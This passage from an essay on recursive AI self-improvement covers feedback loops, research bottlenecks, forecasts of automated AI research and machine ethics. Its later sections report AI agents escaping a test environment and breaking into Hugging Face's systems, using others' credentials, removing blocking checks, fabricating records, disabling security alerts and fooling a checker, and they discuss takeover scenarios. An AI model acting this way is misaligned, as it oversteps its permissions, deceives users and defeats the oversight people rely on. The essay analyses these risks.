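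In a separate analysis, Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them over time. Whether this helps depends on how big the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability, doubling efficiency halves the compute needed for each experiment. But suppose an idea has to be tested in a training run that uses at least 1% as much compute as the company's largest. The company will presumably use better algorithms to get a better model from the same chips, so its largest run will use as much compute as before, and so will a 1% experiment. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data would rule out a software explosion if experiments had to keep pace with the largest training runs. They think it is unclear whether this is necessary, because researchers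 can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

Some improvements may also be useless until a company has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute and capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T increases.

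### Data and a narrow explosion

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this limit by letting a model make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. The same method suits AI R&D because an agent can change a training program and soon see whether the network learns faster, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

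A shortage of data might therefore restrict an explosion to certain fields without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce most economic value. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics but slow progress in messier work.

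A system in such an acceleration could repeatedly pass the software test while failing every version that requires general gains. Narrow gains alone wouldn't make it a superintelligence, but they could still help in other areas. For instance, an AI researcher working only on benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very few examples, which would be useful in almost any field.

### Tasks that are hard to automate

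If AI speeds up some parts of research but not others, the slow parts soon limit overall progress. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts", periods of fast progress that end when the parts that AI hasn't sped up hold back the rest.

Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with speeding up programs, because checking whether a program runs faster takes little computing power. Checking a new network design takes much more, though the potential gains are larger. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI agents working alone on an algorithm seem to reach diminishing returns quickly, as people in the field have often observed informally.

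Many researchers think research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing, will be the last part of research to be automated. People may already be losing their advantage in it. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and the comparison covered single decisions. Choosing a direction for a whole project may be harder, and experts rejected AI agents' attempts at two complete research papers.

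Slow tasks don't necessarily prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. Tom Davidson and colleagues modelled software and hardware research together and found that fast enough automation could in principle trigger explosive growth despite these tasks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. Nobody has measured which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow everything else.

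### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. Forethought replies that better algorithms also speed up training. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can produce either an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, and the generation time won't get shorter if the company always chooses the better model.

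Developers can avoid this floor by repeatedly improving a finished model with further training or a better scaffold, which takes much less time than training a new one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods can improve a model. The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors did not settle the question either.

### Loops through software, chips and factories

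The discussion so far concerns software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. Two wider feedback loops are possible. In the first, AI systems could also design better chips for existing factories to make, and those chips could run more capable systems. In the second, AI systems and robots could also build the factories, machinery and power stations.

| Feedback loop | What improves | Corresponding test | Slowest step |
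|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Code, training methods and weights | Software test, repeated | Training runs and experiments |
| Chip design | Chips, or chips and software together | Hardware or combined test, repeated | Manufacture |
| Full production | All of these, plus the number of chips | None | Construction |

If AI redesigned its chips but its software never changed, the result would be the speed explosion that Chalmers described, except that manufacturing time would keep the doublings from coming ever sooner. If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last but takes 12 months to make, speed grows steadily, doubling at most once a year. Linking the chips to better software, as the combined test requires, allows faster growth because the software can keep improving while the next chip is being made. If software doubled in quality every 4.5 months, it would double three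 or four times during a chip project that AI had shortened to 16 months.

Building more chips of an existing design wouldn't count towards any of the three tests. But doubling the number of chips would let a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, easing a bottleneck that better software may not be able to fix. So a system could be central to a very powerful feedback loop without passing the hardware test.

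A version of this wider loop already operates, but people do the building. More capable models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the software and economic loops add together, and that progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and two economic loops had strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, so progress would accelerate even though no single loop could sustain the acceleration alone.

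They expect the economic loops to be slower, and money may not be enough. Power supplies could run short, and investment can't outgrow the whole economy for long. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The case for linear growth

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that a system can't get far by modifying only itself. He disputes philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at a rate of O/R. O is the effort put into improving the system, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall assumes that recalcitrance also rises with intelligence, because a system will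 probably make the easy discoveries first. The rises in effort and recalcitrance then nearly cancel, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reaches a similar result by comparing machine design with chess, where extra ability brings diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. The post calls it very plausible that machine design follows this pattern, and concludes that Good was not justified in saying an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

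In Jones's model, straight-line growth means that λ − β = −1, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The historical estimates average +0.39, far above that. But the comparison depends on the units, because growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Software efficiency that triples every year is growing exponentially, yet the capability scores it produces on Epoch's index rise linearly, by about 7 points a year. Benthall objects that Bostrom offers no unit of intelligence, but Benthall's own argument lacks one too.

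His other argument avoids this problem. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways to get better at it:

- A system can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It can obtain better data, which has to come from the world outside.

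Lasting progress therefore depends on hardware and data, and a system can't produce either just by editing its own code.

These limits are real, though some may be very far away. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. Present systems also run experiments, and every training run produces new data about how networks learn. Benthall calls his own case "not a decisive argument" against an explosion. It works best against a machine that improves itself by thought alone, and it gives good reason to expect a software explosion to slow down unless the supply of chips and data also keeps growing.

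### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is today, while people still do much of the work. They ask whether AI can achieve a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their calculation has three steps.

1. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually. Growth in efficiency has therefore been steady when the two rose together, which corresponds to an r of about 1 with all inputs counted.
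2. On Epoch's index, algorithms that are ten times as efficient add about 15 points to a model's score. One point therefore takes an improvement in efficiency of about 15%.
3. After an improvement of 15%, research effort has to rise by 15% just to keep up the same pace. So progress accelerates by itself only if each extra point makes AI research more than 15% more productive.

To compare this with experience, they take a gain of 16 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

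Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the twelvefold gain that staff later reported is no more reliable.

The threshold is also uncertain. If r were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 10%, and at 1.9 it would be about 8%, below the calculated 9%. The estimates cited by Chan and colleagues count only labour as an input, and they say that counting all inputs would raise r, so a value of 1 looks low. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold should be higher.

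In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer who correctly forecast the fall in the price of solar power, estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He refers to the same model, but the figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong.

Counting the cost of chips could explain most of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for the same share of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by only about 1.6 times (the cube root of 4). This is about 3% per index point, a fifth of what the loop needs. If AI makes staff only twice as productive, the gain is about a tenth of what the loop needs. Naam's range is therefore reasonable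 for the recent past, and probably closer to the truth than the 9% figure, which Cunningham and colleagues present as generous.

Naam also argues that AI research needs exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. This follows from a positive β and explains how AI could do a large share of the research without any visible acceleration. His claim that progress shows no sign of accelerating now looks weaker, because METR estimated five weeks later that Anthropic's pace had about doubled.

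That doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's inputs were growing too. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics pointed to Anthropic's spending on compute, which seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but chips for experiments and for running AI researchers also matter. Nobody has seen what happens to the pace of progress when a company stops adding chips.

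The loop's weakness so far is also only limited evidence of how strong it will be in the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to be worth more as models improve, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Full automation would also remove the bottleneck created by tasks that people still do. A loop that is five times too weak today could therefore strengthen quickly near full automation, if there were enough compute and data. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They called their calibration "very loose".

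AI companies could measure much of what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with people, but a company could vary the number of AI agents instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

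## When forecasters expect the tests to be passed

The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a loose version of the software test in 2025, but published forecasts don't give a date for the strictest version. Forecasters instead ask when an AI company could do without its programmers, its researchers, or everyone who builds the next model.

Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, the number of years within which they think it is as likely as not to arrive. By her own definition, AI R&D is fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls fairly arbitrary. If the company had been gaining 20 points a year on some index, it would still have to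 gain more than 15 without those staff. Her weakest milestone, "adequacy", requires only that machines working alone make some progress, which could be one point a year.

### An automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone called Automated Coder. The leading AI company reaches it when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People could still choose every experiment at that point, so the milestone is well short of a system that improves itself unaided.

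In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained the method they now prefer. They start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If the uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's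 staff reported in April, the rise from 3 to 19 takes only 13 months, and the date moves to September 2027.

Two other methods, based on the length of tasks AI can complete and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three methods themselves and acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced those choices. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

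### An AI researcher

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern". This is a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. The target has no probability attached, and OpenAI will presumably decide for itself whether it has met it.

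Chan and colleagues report some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. These extend the trend in METR's measure of task length, the time a task takes a human expert. The length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Going from 8-hour tasks to 1,000-hour ones, about six months of full-time work, takes seven doublings. That would take about 21 months at the recent rate, or about four years at the older one.

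Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. This is a good reason to distrust forecast dates based on benchmarks alone. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress had doubled, because Anthropic has released less detail.

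That estimate led to the largest recent revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Roughly, a company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

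The forecasters calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They then tried several ways of projecting forward.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
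| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Assume a software-only explosion in a simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself. The last row also relies on a model that had just failed badly. Its method keeps only the few simulated histories in which progress was fast enough, and in the typical one AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If METR's estimate is too high, the method selects the wrong histories. When the histories also had to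 match a smaller speedup in May, the forecast moved later. The forecasters looked into why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

Others drew similar but weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not by much. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if development continued at full speed. He also quoted Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

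### A successor built without people

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*.

This event could come before or after a Superhuman AI Researcher. If any improvement counts, AI working alone might produce a slightly better model while still being a worse research team than the best people. But the event also requires a company to leave people out, and one with superhuman AI researchers might keep its staff because a mixed team works better or because somebody has to check that the new model is safe. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't depend on that choice, but they are harder to settle, since no company is likely to fire its researchers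 to test them.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The questions covered the whole process rather than one milestone, including how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

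Twenty of the 25 experts interviewed identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and many thought it would make every other AI risk worse. Field and colleagues wrote that all but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about it, as if it were the natural consequence of automation. This doesn't show how likely the experts thought an explosion was. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported instead that all but two said automation could lead to one. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on compute, and five mentioned limits on data.

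Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be wrong. More sceptical interviewees said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows which group is right.

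The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field, because only 14% of those invited took part and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The study also gives no median date, and its interviews took place about a year before METR's work at Anthropic.

### Where forecasters really disagree

Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

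These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical respondent thought 80% likely. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which in the experts' forecasts happens sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a Superhuman AI Researcher only needs to be good at AI research. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The institute ran its survey in April and May, before METR's study.

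Forecasters still disagree widely after allowing for all this. The AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as the institute's AGI. The institute's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. A deliberate slowdown could explain a delay of some years, but probably not most of that difference. The institute also asked when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The answer depends little on how intelligence is defined, yet the medians still differed: 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

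In a small pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

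The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When METR asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement therefore seemed to be about whether AI would be able to do such research, rather than how that ability would affect AI progress. However, the groups were so small that one or two different answers could have moved either median.

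The groups remained far apart on the probability of extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every such event, and the experts' was above 18%.

The pilot's question is harder to satisfy than it looks because the two-year period has to begin by January 2027. A threefold pace that started in mid-2027 would miss the deadline unless progress then sped up further. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a twofold pace, measured against a later baseline.

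### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasters have underestimated AI's technical progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

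AI specialists have made the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations at software engineering.

The AI Futures forecasters have erred in both directions. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By December, a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model.

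*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75%. In November, the group concluded that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The pace estimate and the November conclusion measure different things, so both could be right, but forecast dates that move back by years and then forward again within 12 months should have wide margins of error.

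Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a testable claim and judged it unlikely to come true.

### The hardware and combined tests

Hardly anyone has published a forecast for the hardware or combined test. The closest question in METR's pilot is about the growth of physical compute, which both groups thought was unlikely to speed up much. But that question covers the number of chips, not who designs them. The AI Futures model leaves out automated hardware research, so Lifland and Halstead corrected for this by hand when they estimated how fast AI would advance after an Automated Coder. Halstead thought that, with hardware included, the next stage was quite unlikely to take more than five years.

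A question about the hardware test that somebody could settle would have to specify:

- which design steps the AI system must do, such as architecture, logic and layout, and how long a brief people may give it
- that a factory has made the chip and a version of the same AI system runs on it
- a set of new problems, with limits on time and electricity, on which the system must do better than on its old chips
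- a deadline, and a judge with access to the design records

The judge needs that access because companies may keep their best systems to themselves. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. A company could therefore pass any of the three tests months before outsiders heard about it.

For the combined test, the question must also specify how the improvements are linked. In one version, the system would have to design a chip, and a successor trained on that chip would have to write better training code than the original system could. The deadline should allow time for manufacturing. Even if agents shorten a chip project to 16 months, a three-month training run brings the total to 19. A project that began in December 2026 could then hardly pass before mid-2028, even without setbacks.

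## Whether to worry when ethical ability lags behind

Good wrote that a self-improving machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already predicted that an intelligence explosion could lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict.

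The docility condition is circular as it stands. If people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, they have to trust its advice before they have it under control. They could avoid this problem if the advice were easy to check, as a mathematical proof is, but nobody knows whether it would be.

Good later became much more pessimistic. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes an autobiographical note that Good wrote when he received a computing award in 1998. In it, Good recalled his claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This gives a reason to doubt that people would hold back, but it doesn't explain why the machines would do harm.

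A docile machine does what its controllers want, even if they want something terrible, whereas an ethical machine might refuse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for more than docility, saying that an aligned AI should act "with honesty and integrity, with love for humanity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Ethical capability is the ability to recognise what matters ethically in a situation, judge it well and act on that judgement reliably.

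1. A system that improves itself gains power to act in the world.
2. Its ethical capability does not automatically rise along with that power.
3. Faults in its aims can pass to the systems it helps to build.
4. So people have reason to worry if a system passes one of the self-improvement tests before it is ethically mature.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people might not notice and correct the faults in time. If people could always retrain a faulty system before it did serious harm, ethical development could safely come last. An intelligence explosion would leave them less time, but they could miss a fault at today's pace too.

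### Whether self-improvement brings power

A chess program that rewrites itself to play better can still only play chess, but a system that improves AI needs to be good at programming, which is also useful for breaking into computers. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

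OpenAI adds that the model needs the right tools and access to do this. A very capable system on an isolated computer has little power, so developers can let ability grow while they restrict access, as long as the restrictions work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Power over the physical world may grow more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. The premise is therefore strongest for systems that get better at programming and research, and for harm they can do through computers.

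### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor distinguishes several ways a machine could be moral. The classification helps show what a system would need in order to redesign itself safely.

| Kind | What it is | Example | If it redesigns itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects | A robot jockey that replaces child jockeys in camel races | Nothing in it takes account of the new effects |
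| Implicit ethical agent | Its design prevents certain harms | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | The safeguards may disappear or no longer fit |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can reason about ethics | A relief program that weighs whom to help first | It can judge the redesign on ethical grounds |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentions and free will | An ordinary adult | It can also bear responsibility for the result |

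The designers of an implicit ethical agent deal in advance with the situations they foresee. A cash machine, for example, needs no ethical reasoning of its own because its designers built it to pay out the right amount. A system that rewrites itself and takes on new kinds of work will meet situations its designers never considered, and a rewrite may accidentally remove a safeguard. A self-redesigning system should therefore be at least an explicit ethical agent, unless people approve every important change.

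Developers could keep safeguards outside the code the system can edit. This is reasonable for small experiments, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did this with its tests. But one of its agents fooled a checker it couldn't see, so the boundary has to hold up against a system looking for ways to raise its score.

It's less clear whether the system would have to be a full ethical agent. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* allows that moral machines could exist, but argues that they would have to be full moral agents, and that a machine which only models moral behaviour would not qualify. This distinction matters more for deciding whether a machine can deserve blame than for safety. A system with no inner life that always judged and acted well would do no more harm than a conscious one that did the same.

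Moor's explicit agents can reason about ethics, but good reasoning doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A person can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

### The moral Turing Test

The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing Test in 2000. The simplest version is a Turing Test in which the judge asks only about morality. A machine could fail this version by being noticeably better than people, so the philosophers also described a comparative version. Judges read pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person.

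Two studies suggest that language models now do well at the verbal part of ethics. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4. Without knowing who had written them, participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once told that a computer had written some of them, participants identified those more often than expected by chance, possibly because the answers seemed too good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the ethics columnist of The New York Times.

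Participants in both studies rated pieces of writing, but Allen and his colleagues wanted judges to compare actions. A language model learns from a lot of human writing about right and wrong, so we should expect it to be able to write a thoughtful paragraph on the subject. The ratings also measure what readers find persuasive, which may differ from what is right.

Acting well is harder than giving good advice, partly because the system may gain from doing wrong. A model loses nothing by advising an office worker not to use a colleague's password, but an agent that can't finish its own task without the password has a reason to use it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that were blocking their progress and made up replacement records without telling the user. The same models would very probably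 have condemned all of this if asked.

The other difficulty is that nobody points out an ethical question when it comes up in ordinary work. One OpenAI agent was instructed not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. A judge who asked this agent whether it is acceptable to switch off a security system would have learned very little about what it was going to do. Tugui's GROW-AI test, which includes ethical maturity among its criteria, has a similar weakness because it relies on the system's own journal.

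A more useful moral test would compare records of what people and machines did in the same job, as the comparative version was meant to. Even then, matching an average person may be too low a standard for a system that runs in thousands of copies. A person who does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks may do so only once in several years, but a system with the same error rate that completes a million tasks a day would do so 100 times a day.

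### Whether greater intelligence brings better aims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reach a similar conclusion from the way AI researchers use the word "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. A machine with a great deal of this ability and the goal of making paperclips would be extremely good at making paperclips, but nothing in the definition implies that it would be honest or would ever choose to stop.

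Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that people expect intelligent machines to be moral because of a psychological bias. People like intelligence, so they tend to assume that an intelligent person has other good qualities. Hall made a more specific case for moral machines, noting that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation may come from human minds and societies. People with high IQs may, for example, have better-paid jobs and more to lose from prison, and neither would apply to a machine.

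A better argument for the view that intelligence improves ethics assumes that some moral claims are true in the way that mathematical claims are. A more intelligent being would then be better at discovering them, just as it would be better at discovering theorems. Chalmers notes that Kant's followers tend to think reason limits what a rational being can value, while Hume's followers deny this. If Kant's followers are right, a sufficiently rational machine would know what is right and care about it.

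Language models seem to support half of this argument, since they got better at answering moral questions as they became more capable in general. But the agents that borrowed credentials and invented records show that a system can know a rule and still break it. Hume's followers would expect this, because they hold that knowing a fact doesn't by itself create a desire. A defender of the Kantian view could reply that these systems aren't rational enough yet. That may be so, but then the view offers no reassurance about any system that exists or is likely to exist soon.

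The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show that bad aims are likely. A model trained on human writing and then rewarded for helpful answers is far more likely to care about people's instructions than about paperclips. The argument for concern only requires that good aims are not automatic, which is a much weaker claim than the thesis and easier to defend.

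### Why good aims are hard to specify

Even a developer with the best intentions has to decide which aims to give a system. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the problem with an imaginary genie that has unlimited power and takes every instruction literally. It will return in 50 years, demand a complete set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. Muehlhauser and Helm then apply some well-known moral theories to a machine with similar powers.

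If the machine's goal is to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating a single blissful experience. Defining pleasure in terms of the human brain wouldn't help much. Some neuroscientists think that pleasure is a kind of gloss that particular brain regions add to sensations, and the machine could apply the maximum gloss to the experience of lying on the ground. If its goal is to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everybody. If its goal is to satisfy people's desires, changing those desires may be easier than satisfying them, especially since desires conflict both between people and within the same person.

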